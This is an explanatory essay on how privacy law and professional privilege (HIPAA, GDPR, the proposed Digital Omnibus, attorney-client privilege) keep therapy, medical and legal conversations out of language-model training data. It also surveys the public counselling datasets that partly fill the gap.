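# How privacy rules over sensitive conversations shape what AI models can learn

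## Confidential conversations and how language models learn behaviour

Psychotherapists, doctors and lawyers have to keep what their clients tell them secret, so most of these conversations never become public text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text, much of it from the public web. People bring many of the same problems to chatbots. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of more than 1,800 people in which 24% had used a language model for mental health needs. If the training data contains few real sessions, models may handle such conversations worse than they could, and it is not obvious that anyone can fix this without breaching confidentiality. Most of the research concerns therapy, though the same question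 arises in medicine and law.

### One message and three replies

Scholich and colleagues wrote a series of messages from a fictional client torn between his girlfriend and his family. They sent the messages to seven chatbots in May 2024, then had 17 licensed therapists answer the same messages and comment on the replies from three of the chatbots. Pi, a companion chatbot, told the client it was unfortunate that his girlfriend had reacted with anger and threats, and that he deserved someone who respected him. One therapist thought this was unfair to the girlfriend, given how little anyone knew about her. Another pointed out that the couple might have met last night or three years ago. A third would rather have asked the client what exactly worried him and what he thought he should say.

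If this client had posted the message on a forum, a user with difficult parents would probably have described them and then told the client to stay or to leave. In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared 138,758 replies to 24,114 posts from 55 mental health communities on Reddit with chatbots' answers to the same posts. The forum users told stories of their own and took sides. When someone asked about the antidepressant Lexapro, one user answered that it had not worked and another that it had. The chatbots listed benefits and side effects, and used "I", "me" and "my" 70% less often than the forum users.

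A model trained to continue texts like these would learn a different habit from each. It would learn from the therapist's reply to answer a painful message with a question and hold back advice, and from the forum to offer experience and a verdict. Pi's reply combines comfort with a judgment, and replies like it do become training text because developers often train one model on another's output.

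Saha and colleagues found that forum users also ask for clarification and follow up, which the chatbots mostly failed to do. The public web therefore contains many examples of people asking questions, but it mostly lacks examples of a trained person asking questions for an hour with some purpose in mind, then seeing the same client again the next week.

### The stages of training

Developers build a chatbot's behaviour in stages, and a confidential conversation would do something different at each.

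Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model sees the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next. More exactly, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(token *t* | all the tokens before *t*)

A language model is trained on a corpus, the text that its developers have collected. A question that a therapist asks in a confidential session is not in any document, so it adds nothing to that training. *Large language models for mental health* (2024) gives an example of the consequence, in which a patient with depression tells a model that they want to stop taking their antidepressants. Without further training or instruction, the model answers with whatever resembles its training text.

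In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that to continue a web forum discussion well, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals, personalities and ways of writing. They call these simulated characters personas and hold that later training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) offers a similar hypothesis, that the assistant's character is pieced together from many speakers and inherits whatever values come with the pieces. Part of this now has direct support from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which located internal directions corresponding to character traits very early in pretraining. Those directions could still steer the same model after all its later training.

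If that picture is roughly right, it matters whose words are in the training data. In the experiments in *Can AI Relate* (2024), GPT-4 answered Reddit posts in the style of a social media post, a mental health forum or a clinician. A model has seen many real examples of the forum style, but for the clinician's style it presumably has to rely on textbooks, fiction, advice columns and the few published sessions.

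Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The set often consists of demonstrations, each pairing a message with the response the developers want the model to learn to imitate. A therapy transcript converts easily into this form, because each thing the therapist says can serve as the response and everything before it as the message. For *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at the health company Sword Health, psychologists labelled 19 human therapy transcripts containing 868 therapist turns, or about 46 possible demonstrations per transcript.

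The last stage of training uses scores instead of imitation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Other versions take the score from a second model or an automatic check. Raters usually judge one reply at a time, and a reply that is good on its own may not be a good step in a treatment. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and therapists rated chatbot answers above therapists' answers for clarity, respect and supportiveness. The users still preferred human therapists, and the therapists were reluctant to recommend chatbots for more than general information. Training on those ratings would move a model towards the chatbot's style.

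### What a real session would add

Some of what therapists do is hard to learn from isolated sentences because it depends on timing. Baldo and colleagues sort therapist turns into ten "moves", one of which covers pacing and repair after a misstep. Their example is a therapist who says, "I think I moved too quickly there. How did that land for you?" A model can already produce that sentence, but learning when to use it requires the preceding twenty minutes of the session, including the client's signs of having been rushed. The move is also rare. In the transcripts that the psychologists labelled, some of which were synthetic, it appeared 9 times, compared with 1,472 for ordinary inquiry. The psychologists had low agreement on where it occurred, so the count is rough, but training data would clearly need to include a lot of sessions to contain many repairs.

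Follow-up questions also depend on what came before. Stade, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, noted that a language model can write an alternative to a gloomy belief in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, but were sceptical that it could lead a client, one question at a time, to doubt the belief for themselves. Textbooks describe this questioning and give polished examples, but real sessions also include the questions that didn't work and what the therapist tried next.

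One therapist interviewed by Scholich and colleagues said that therapy at the first appointment looks very different from therapy a year later. The archive behind *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) holds 1,610 sessions from only 37 clients, about 44 each, and a record like that can show whether something said in one session made any difference months later. If someone has also recorded the client's symptoms, a developer could in principle reward a model for recovery instead of for pleasing a rater. Stade, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues argue in *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy* (2024) that clinical effectiveness and safety should be the primary goals of training, since a client can be thoroughly engaged with a chatbot and get no better.

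Silence is a harder case, because even open archives of confidential sessions would not necessarily capture it. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) used real clinical sessions, but nobody had kept the recordings, so the data lacked tone, pacing and affect. *MyMentorLLM* (2026) notes that therapy is not an exchange of polished written messages, and that text-only simulations leave out much of what passes between two people in a room. A long pause before an answer may be the most informative event in a session, but an ordinary transcript omits it. A text model's trouble with pauses therefore comes at least partly from working with text, whatever the privacy rules allow.

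A modest number of sessions would probably have the most effect during fine-tuning. A few thousand transcripts would be a tiny share of a pretraining corpus but a large set of demonstrations. Sessions with measured outcomes would be even more useful at the reward stage, but they are presumably the scarcest.

### Three kinds of protection

Confidentiality is a professional's duty not to disclose what a client or patient has said. Privilege is a legal right to keep certain professional communications out of court, and a client can forfeit it by disclosing them to outsiders. Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use and share information about identifiable people, whether or not a professional is involved.

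A therapy client who lets an AI laboratory train on a session transcript releases the therapist from confidentiality to that extent and may forfeit privilege over the contents, but keeps any rights under data protection law. Someone who types the same story into a general-purpose chatbot may have no professional who owes them confidentiality.

### The causal claim

Stade and colleagues write that psychotherapy transcripts are "likely poorly represented" in training data, and that privacy and ethical concerns make this difficult to change. The full argument has four steps.

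1. Rules restrict access to confidential conversations.
2. Restricted access skews the corpus.
3. The skewed corpus leaves gaps in the model's behaviour.
4. A remedy closes the gaps.

Each link needs its own kind of evidence, and evidence for one does little for the next.

Showing that rules restrict access requires both the rules and examples of them hindering researchers. Such examples are not hard to find. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) searched for every public counselling dataset with authentic messages and responses from real counselling settings, found three, and attributed the scarcity to privacy and consent. For *The Language of Attachment* (2025), privacy concerns kept researchers from moving their therapy transcripts to a faster computer. But they were also short of transcripts because the expert annotation they needed takes so long. Cost, caution and habit keep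 sessions from being shared too, and changing the law would not remove those obstacles.

In one rough comparison, there is well over a hundred times as much text about therapy as text from therapy sessions. The corpus assembled for *coTherapist* (2026), a small model meant to support clinicians, contains 311 books and manuals, 250 sets of lecture notes and handouts, and transcripts of 552 recorded lectures, roughly 750 million tokens in all. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics* analysed 119,233 utterances from real sessions, which is under four million words even at a generous 30 words per utterance. This compares one team's reading list with an unusually large archive of sessions. Settling the matter would require counts for the corpora of the leading models, which their developers mostly do not publish.

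The link between a model's training corpus and its behaviour is the weakest step in the argument. Comparing a chatbot with a therapist can show that they differ, but not why. A clean experiment would train two models identically, except that one corpus would include many therapy sessions, and compare their behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors* identifies a broader question, which parts of the pretraining data form a persona, as a natural next step for research. Without that experiment, researchers can still check whether the gap between chatbot and therapist is already present in a model before its later training.

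Possible remedies include demonstrations by clinicians, simulated sessions, de-identified records, and training under differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the resulting model. To show that a remedy works, researchers have to test the model before and after the remedy, using conversations it has not trained on and a standard set by professionals. A successful remedy would help users, but it would not prove that privacy rules caused the fault by keeping transcripts out of training. Demonstrations by clinicians, for example, might repair a fault that had nothing to do with missing transcripts.

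### The rival explanation

The main alternative explanation is that models learn enough about good therapy in pretraining, but later training for helpfulness or safety suppresses it. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the models tested may have rushed to solve clients' problems because RLHF concentrates on helping users with tasks and giving them advice. Safety training could also explain why models often refer users to a professional and offer nothing more. Some experimental evidence supports this explanation. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) found that preference training made the timing of small open models' questions less like that of human supporters. Outside therapy, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that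 later training makes models match human behaviour less well.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the cause is the lack of therapy sessions in the training data, a model that has only been pretrained should already show the gap, and changing the rewards alone should do little to close it. If the cause is later training, the pretrained model should behave more like a therapist than the finished model does, and a better reward or even a better prompt should restore that behaviour.

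A change over the past two years seems to favour later training as the explanation. The models of 2024 gave too much advice, while the newer ones that Baldo and colleagues tested in 2026 ask too many questions. Therapy sessions did not become public in bulk in between, so something other than their absence probably changed the behaviour. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different kinds of therapy and different ways of labelling it. Chiu and colleagues suggested that RLHF may be behind the excess of advice, and Baldo and colleagues suggest the same for the excess of questions. Rewards can push models towards questions, as they appear to have done in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025). But an explanation that fits both faults is weak until someone shows which rewards produce which fault.

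The two accounts are compatible. Raters judge single replies partly because those are what developers have available to show them. If developers had records of whole treatments and their results, they could reward something closer to what therapists aim for. Confidentiality may therefore be one reason later training goes wrong.

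## What health privacy, data protection and professional privilege allow

The laws that protect therapy sessions, medical consultations and legal advice usually allow people to train models on these conversations under certain conditions, such as the client signing a particular form, someone removing details that identify the client, or an authority accepting the work as research. Each condition makes a different kind of conversation available for training. A large hospital with a legal department can meet most of these conditions, but a therapist who works alone will probably never try.

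### Who HIPAA covers

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule, a regulation from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), governs identifiable health information but binds only the groups defined in 45 CFR 160.103. These are health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims, providers who send standard transactions such as insurance claims electronically, and "business associates", the companies that handle health information for any of them. A therapist who never bills an insurer can fall outside HIPAA, though state confidentiality law and licensing rules still apply.

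When someone describes their depression to a general-purpose chatbot, the developer has no duty under HIPAA, even if the message repeats word for word what the person told a psychiatrist. The same is true of most mood trackers and wellness apps that people download for themselves. But if a clinic gives its patients an app as part of their care, the developer is usually a business associate and HIPAA applies.

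Other laws fill some of the gap. HHS reminds companies that share health information that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act also applies to them and bars deceptive disclosure statements. A company that promises secrecy and then trains on its users' conversations therefore risks an enforcement case and may have to delete the model. In 2022, an FTC settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission, along with any algorithms built from the data. But the FTC Act is much weaker against a company whose terms openly disclose the training.

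A few states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) requires consent to collect health data beyond what the requested service needs, and training a future model will often go beyond that need. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots bars suppliers from selling users' messages to third parties or sharing them, with narrow exceptions. This keeps one company's chats out of another's training data but has much less effect on a company that trains on its own users' chats. Also in 2025, Illinois required therapists to get written consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session, so the client decides whether an AI transcript exists.

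### Psychotherapy notes and session transcripts

According to HHS, the Privacy Rule generally treats all health information alike, but it distinguishes a mental health professional's private "psychotherapy notes" from the medical record. The rule defines these, in 45 CFR 164.501, as notes that the professional records, in any medium, to document or analyse what people said in a counselling session, and keeps separate from the rest of the record. The definition excludes prescriptions, session times, test results and summaries of diagnosis, symptoms or progress.

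Almost any use of psychotherapy notes requires the patient's signed authorisation under 45 CFR 164.508. Exceptions allow the therapist who wrote the notes to use them for treatment, and a clinic to use them in its own programmes where students and practitioners learn counselling under supervision. Nothing in the wording of the second exception extends it to training an AI model.

The authorisation form has to describe the information, identify who will release and receive it, and give a purpose and an expiry. A clinic cannot combine the form with a general consent form, and normally cannot make treatment depend on the patient signing it. The patient can revoke the authorisation later, but that does not undo what the clinic has already done in reliance on it. If a laboratory has already received the notes and trained a model on them, HIPAA gives the patient no obvious way to have them removed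 from the model.

A full transcript of a therapy session may not count as a psychotherapy note. If a telehealth platform records every session automatically and files the result in the patient's chart, no professional has written it and it isn't kept separate from the rest of the record. A recording that a therapist makes to review their own work, and keeps out of the chart, has a better claim to the special protection, because the definition covers notes in any medium. A therapist's brief private impressions can therefore have stronger protection than a full transcript of the client's own words, even though the transcript seems more private.

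A transcript outside the special category is still protected health information. A clinic can use it without authorisation for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include quality improvement. Tuning a model for a hospital's own staff might count as health care operations, but the rule requires authorisation to sell transcripts to an AI laboratory.

Under 45 CFR 164.512(i), a review board can waive the authorisation for research if the risk to privacy is minimal and the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver or without the identifiable data. Researchers can make that case more easily for old records, whose patients may have moved or died, than for new ones, whose patients can be asked when they come in.

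### Two ways to de-identify a record

De-identification means removing or altering details so that a record no longer identifies a person. Once a record meets the legal standard, HIPAA no longer applies to it, and its holder can sell it or train a model on it. HHS recognises two methods, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination, both set out in 45 CFR 164.514.

Safe Harbor is a list. The holder removes 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

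- names, and most places smaller than a state;
- every part of a date except the year, and ages over 89;
- telephone and fax numbers, email, web and IP addresses;
- social security, medical record, insurance, account and licence numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers;
- fingerprints, voice prints and full-face photographs;
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. HHS's guidance on de-identification gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Another example is a patient whose delivery of an unusually large number of children at once was reported in newspapers.

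Removing the listed identifiers works well for a form with fields but less well for a conversation, where the story itself often identifies the person. Voice prints are on the list, so audio is also hard to release this way. As a result, the law will usually keep the pauses and tone of voice that an ordinary transcript already lacks out of the released data.

Expert Determination relies on a judgment rather than Safe Harbor's list. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find and document that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a person from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The rule sets no numerical threshold for that risk. An expert can keep dates that Safe Harbor would remove, or cut an anecdote that it would allow. The phrase "anticipated recipient" is awkward to apply to a public chatbot,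 because anyone who uses it could receive a passage the model has memorised.

HIPAA also allows partly de-identified records to be shared as a limited data set, which keeps dates and towns but drops names and other direct identifiers. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify anyone. The records are still protected health information and can be used only for research, public health and health care operations, so a limited data set suits a university study better than a commercial product.

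American courts have given little guidance on this. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, a patient sued after the University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google years of patient records for research on predictive models. Names had been removed, but the records still included dates and free-text notes. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2023 because the patient had not shown an injury, so it never decided whether the sharing was lawful. Satisfying the regulation also doesn't establish how well either method hides people's identities in practice.

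### What a vendor may do

Telehealth platforms, transcription services and tools that write up a doctor's notes process far more conversations than any researcher. As business associates, these vendors can do only what their contract with the clinic and the Privacy Rule allow, and under 45 CFR 164.504(e) the contract generally cannot permit anything the clinic could not do. The rule makes exceptions for the vendor's own management and administration, and for combining data from several clinics to analyse how those clinics operate. Training a general product for other customers is hard to justify under either exception.

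Under HHS guidance, a vendor can de-identify patient information only if its contract with the clinic allows it. Once the vendor removes the identifiers, HIPAA no longer protects the information, and the vendor can use it to train any model. HIPAA does not require anyone to ask the patient, so one contract clause may determine whether thousands of sessions become training data.

### Health data under the GDPR

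Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a chatbot company that stores a user's account of their panic attacks processes health data, just as a psychiatrist does.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and the developer also needs one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6. The exception for medical care covers people treating the patient under a duty of secrecy, so a developer cannot rely on it to train a model. The main remaining options are explicit consent and scientific research. The research exception needs a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes while someone keeps the key). Member states can add their own conditions for health data, so researchers may be able to use records without asking each patient in one country but not in another.

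Consent is especially difficult for conversations because people talk about other people. A client can consent to the use of his own health data, but when he describes his mother's bipolar disorder, he also discloses her health data, and she has not consented. The client can also withdraw his consent. A laboratory can then delete the transcript, but it has no simple way to remove the transcript's influence from a model already trained on it.

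In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the Article 9 prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. This is a problem for large web corpora because any broad crawl of the web contains many sensitive items.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out when an AI model counts as anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that a user could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both assessments must allow for all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board does not treat a model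 as anonymous merely because it consists of numbers.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation, though regulators could still punish the training. If the model retains personal data, a regulator can, in a serious case, order the developer to erase the model. The Board also accepted that a company's "legitimate interest" can be a legal ground for training, provided that the training is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh the interest. But it did not analyse Article 9. A developer can therefore learn from the opinion how regulators will judge a finished model, but very little about whether it may use therapy transcripts to train one.

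### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change Article 9. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The package is not yet law, and negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position. Rijo (*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament, and Rudl expects its position in February 2027.

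A June draft from the Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would add an exception to Article 9 for "incidental and residual" processing of sensitive data while developing or operating an AI system. A developer who relied on it would have to take steps to keep such data out, for instance by filtering at collection, and remove any found later. If removal were impossible or required disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the developer would have to stop the data from shaping outputs or reaching third parties. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the same limits in the text that the Council agreed in October.

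Under the June draft's explanatory recitals, the exception would not apply where the sensitive data is necessary for the purpose of the processing, in which case the developer would need one of the existing exceptions. It also would not cover sensitive data that people give to an AI system once it is in use. A forum post about antidepressants that a crawler collected by accident could therefore stay in a corpus if the developer had tried to filter out such data. An archive of therapy sessions could not be included under this exception, because a developer would not acquire it incidentally. If anything, the change would make it legally safer for developers to train on data with the existing imbalance.

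A separate new article would confirm legitimate interest as a legal ground for using personal data in AI. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that the added safeguards only repeat duties companies already have. This criticism has some force for ordinary personal data but goes too far for health data, because a legal ground under Article 6 does not lift the separate prohibition in Article 9. It is less clear how much sensitive data a corpus can hold before that data no longer counts as residual. According to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the European data protection authorities asked in February 2026 for clarity on the exception's scope.

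The rules on pseudonymised data may matter more for therapy archives than the exception written for AI. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation. Cornelißen explains that, under the new article, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. A hospital could in principle replace the names in its transcripts, keep the key and pass the text to a laboratory, and Article 9 would no longer apply to the laboratory. The hospital would still need a legal ground for its own handling of the data. The laboratory would also have to be unable to work out who was speaking, which is hard to claim when a transcript contains an hour of someone's life story and the laboratory can search online for the details.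 EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *Omnibus Table GDPR* (2026) for leaving questions of identifiability to the existing definition and to guidance from regulators.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation, (EU) 2025/327, creates another route. It is already in force and will require many holders of electronic health data to make it available for "secondary use", meaning purposes other than treating the patient. Most of these duties begin in March 2029. The permitted purposes include health research, which under the regulation expressly includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms.

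An applicant who gets a permit from a national health data access body works on the data inside a secure computing environment. The data is anonymised by default and pseudonymised where the purpose requires it. Patients can opt out without giving a reason. Applicants can take away only results that contain no personal data, so a model trained inside would presumably have to pass something like the Board's test for anonymity before an applicant could take it out.

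This could bring developers many medical records but few conversations. The regulation covers data that already exists in electronic form, and most clinics do not keep transcripts. It also exempts individuals and companies with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover, unless a member state decides otherwise. A psychotherapist in private practice therefore usually has no duty to contribute, and the conversations that are included will come disproportionately from hospitals and other large providers.

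### Privilege and the lawyer's duty

In US law, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The privilege belongs to the client, and disclosure normally forfeits it, on the reasoning that someone who shares a secret does not need a court's help to keep it. There is an exception for people the lawyer needs in order to give the advice. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended the privilege to an accountant who was helping a lawyer understand a client's affairs. A laboratory collecting training data would not fit this exception, because it is not helping the lawyer advise the client.

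A client who donates the text of a legal consultation can therefore lose the privilege that protected it, a risk that donating a blood test does not carry. An opponent in a lawsuit could demand the donated text, and might argue that the client has also given up protection for other communications on the same subject. Donating the text of a therapy session carries a similar risk, because the Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapist's privilege in federal cases in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996).

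Removing the client's name may not be enough to preserve privilege. Privilege protects what client and lawyer told each other, but usually not the client's identity, so de-identified text still discloses what the privilege covers. Disputes often end up in public court files, and an opponent who knows the facts would recognise them in the text. This weakens the argument a law firm could make that text discloses nothing if nobody can connect it to a client. Courts have had little occasion to decide the point for training data.

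A lawyer's duty of confidentiality is broader than attorney-client privilege and applies even without a lawsuit. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6, which the states have adopted in varying forms, covers all information relating to the representation, whatever its source. The official comment on the rule lets lawyers discuss a case as a hypothetical if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could work out the client's identity or the situation. This is the profession's closest equivalent to a de-identification standard, and it is demanding because it protects the situation, which a model would learn from, as well as the client's identity.

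In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs, and warned that standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough. A firm that wanted to train a model on ten years of consultations would have to explain the risk to each client, including former clients who were dissatisfied.

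### Rulings on chats with public AI tools

In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, held that privilege did not cover documents a fraud defendant had produced with Anthropic's Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and the defendant had not used it on his lawyers' instructions. He also could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others, including the authorities. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff left open whether a chatbot might count as the lawyer's helper, like the accountant in *Kovel*, if the lawyer had told the client to use it.

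In the same month, a federal court in Michigan was more protective of a user's AI conversations. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, it refused a company's request for a self-represented opponent's exchanges with ChatGPT, relying on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for litigation. People lose that protection if they disclose the material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. The court regarded ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person who had received a disclosure.

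The rulings are compatible, since sharing with almost any outsider can end privilege, while work-product protection survives most sharing. Both come from trial courts, so neither binds other judges. Rakoff's reliance on the privacy policy matters most for training. If permission to train counts against confidentiality, careful law firms will buy tools whose contracts forbid training. Conversations involving lawyers will then move to products that don't use them for training, and the conversations left in consumer products will mostly be those of people without a lawyer.

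### One client's two conversations

Suppose the fire chief of a small town has slept badly since a warehouse fire that made the local news. He tells a therapist about the fire and about his mother, who has bipolar disorder and the same insomnia. The therapist asks what he thinks about when he is awake at four in the morning, and waits for him to answer. A month later the town moves to dismiss him, and he sees an employment lawyer. She asks when he told the town about his condition and when the town's letter arrived, because a worker usually has 180 or 300 days to file a federal disability discrimination charge.

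The European rows below assume that he lives in the EU.

| Route | The therapy session | The legal consultation |
|---|---|---|
| His written permission | The whole transcript in the US; in the EU, his mother's diagnosis is still a problem | The whole conversation, though he probably forfeits privilege over it |
| Safe Harbor | The questions and answers, without names, town, exact dates or voice; probably not his job or the fire | HIPAA does not normally apply; the same deletions would leave privileged content and remove the dates the advice depends on |
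| Expert Determination | Perhaps the dates as well, if the expert alters the story enough | No legal equivalent |
| A vendor's contract | A de-identified transcript, if the clinic agreed to that | Nothing without his informed consent |
| EU research exception | A pseudonymised transcript, where national law permits | Little, since lawyers' secrecy rules still apply |
| Digital Omnibus exception, if it passes | Stray fragments that he or others posted online | Stray fragments about his health |
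| European Health Data Space | Whatever a larger clinic put in his electronic record, used in a secure environment | Nothing |
| His own chat with a public chatbot | Whatever he types, if the terms and local law allow it | The same |

De-identification removes less of what a model could learn from the therapy session than from the legal consultation. Without the fire and the town, a model could still learn that the therapist asked about four in the morning and then waited for an answer, provided that someone had marked the pause. The lawyer's skill lay in asking for two dates and counting the days between them. An editor could shift both dates by the same amount to preserve the gap and the lesson, but the text would still be a privileged conversation.

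Chatbot conversations, in the last row, involve the least paperwork and will probably supply the most text. A chat might contain a client's fear of losing his job and perhaps his mother's diagnosis, along with a model's replies. A developer that trains on millions of such chats learns a great deal about how clients talk, but gets no examples of what a therapist or lawyer would have asked next.

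## Surveys of the public data on sensitive conversations

Most downloadable data about people's troubles is public because people posted it, performed it for an audience, or had it published in an institution's records. Each route includes some kinds of talk and excludes others, so even a collection of everything available would be an unrepresentative sample of what happens in consulting rooms and law offices. *PsyDial* (Qiu and Lan, 2025) compares ten English and Chinese datasets for mental health support and labels only one, PsyQA, as both real and open. PsyQA contains about 22,000 questions from a public Chinese support platform and 56,000 answers, with no further exchange after any answer.

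### Forum posts

PsyQA's forum answers average 525 Chinese characters. Qiu and Lan also measured a private archive of real counselling chats, where the counsellors averaged 24 characters per message. Someone who answers a forum post may get only one chance to reply, so they cover whatever might help, whereas a counsellor can ask about one thing and wait for the response.

English forum data is much the same. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reviewed earlier collections from Twitter, Reddit and online support groups and found that they consisted of single exchanges or very short conversations. Forums also over-represent bad moments, because people write when something has gone wrong, and those who recover presumably have little reason to come back and explain how.

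Some developers turn forum posts into dialogues. Because real counselling sessions are confidential, *SMILE* (2023) uses ChatGPT to rewrite public questions and answers as multi-turn conversations, producing about 55,000 dialogues. These resemble counselling more than the original posts do, but the advice still comes from people who replied without first asking the poster any questions.

### Paid peer support

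ESConv, the dataset that Liu and colleagues built, is popular enough that *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of emotional support systems, has a separate overview of the publications based on it. Its speakers are crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Applicants for the supporter role took a tutorial and an exam, which 425 of 5,449 passed. In a survey, help-seekers chose one of five problems, such as a job crisis or a breakup, and described their situation. In 75.2% of the chats, they said they were going through the problem at the time. The distress was therefore often real, though the chats were paid tasks that lasted 23 minutes on average.

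Liu and colleagues based the supporters' training on a standard model of helping skills but removed the parts they considered too risky for amateurs. They substituted comforting for the "insight" stage, in which the helper offers new interpretations of someone's behaviour, and dropped "challenging", which means pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs. ESConv therefore gives a model few examples of the questioning that leads a client to doubt a gloomy belief.

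The researchers then selected for successful conversations. From the 2,472 they collected, they discarded any that the help-seeker had not finished or that had fewer than 16 messages. An automatic check screened the rest, mainly on the two speakers' ratings, and normally required the help-seeker's distress to have fallen by at least one point on a five-point scale. The researchers reviewed 130 of the chats that passed without that improvement, concluded that most of the help-seekers had read the scale backwards, and corrected and kept 92%. In the 1,053 conversations that the paper describes (the public release has 1,300), average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14, but some improvement was inevitable because the conversations were chosen partly for it.

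### Performed sessions

AnnoMI contains demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a method that draws out a client's own reasons for changing a habit such as smoking. Wu, Balloccu and colleagues found 346 suitable videos on YouTube and Vimeo and got permission to use 119 of them, which contain 133 conversations (*Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues*, 2023). The average conversation lasts about eight minutes, judging by the annotators' workload.

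Of these conversations, 110 show good practice and 23 show bad practice. The bad ones are shorter and contain only 9% of the utterances. Wu and colleagues suggest that practitioners film fewer bad examples, and that the owners of those videos were less likely to reply or consent. The bad sessions are also bad on purpose, and one video is titled "The Ineffective Physician". They are useful for teaching beginners what to avoid, but they differ from sessions in which a competent therapist misjudges a client and has to recover.

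Wu and colleagues asked their ten expert annotators whether the conversations resembled real ones, and six replied. Five agreed at least somewhat that the therapists resembled real ones, and four agreed at least somewhat that the clients did. The researchers consider this sufficient evidence of realism, but six people's judgments from memory are weak support for that conclusion.

*Speaker and Time-aware Joint Contextual Learning for Dialogue-act Classification in Counselling Conversations* (Malhotra, Waheed and colleagues, 2021) introduced HOPE, a dataset of 212 counselling sessions transcribed from YouTube. Malhotra and colleagues used YouTube because they had trouble finding public counselling sessions, which usually contain sensitive personal information. The dataset covers cognitive behavioural therapy, child therapy and family therapy. The paper describes its sources only as publicly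 available, pre-recorded counselling videos and does not distinguish actors from real clients. Real clients do sometimes appear on film, as in a well-known 1965 teaching film in which a woman named Gloria had one session with each of three famous therapists. But clients and therapists who are willing to make their sessions public are unusual.

KokoroChat is a Japanese corpus of typed sessions in which counsellors play both parts. *KokoroChat* (2025) uses role-play because real sessions raise privacy problems and crowdworkers need strict training. *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026) reports 6,589 hour-long sessions by professionals and trainees, with about 600,000 utterances, which makes the corpus much larger than AnnoMI, which has about 17 hours in total. After each session, the person playing the client scored it on 20 items, so the corpus includes sessions that a client found less helpful.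 However, the client is also a counsellor and presumably knows what a helpful answer looks like.

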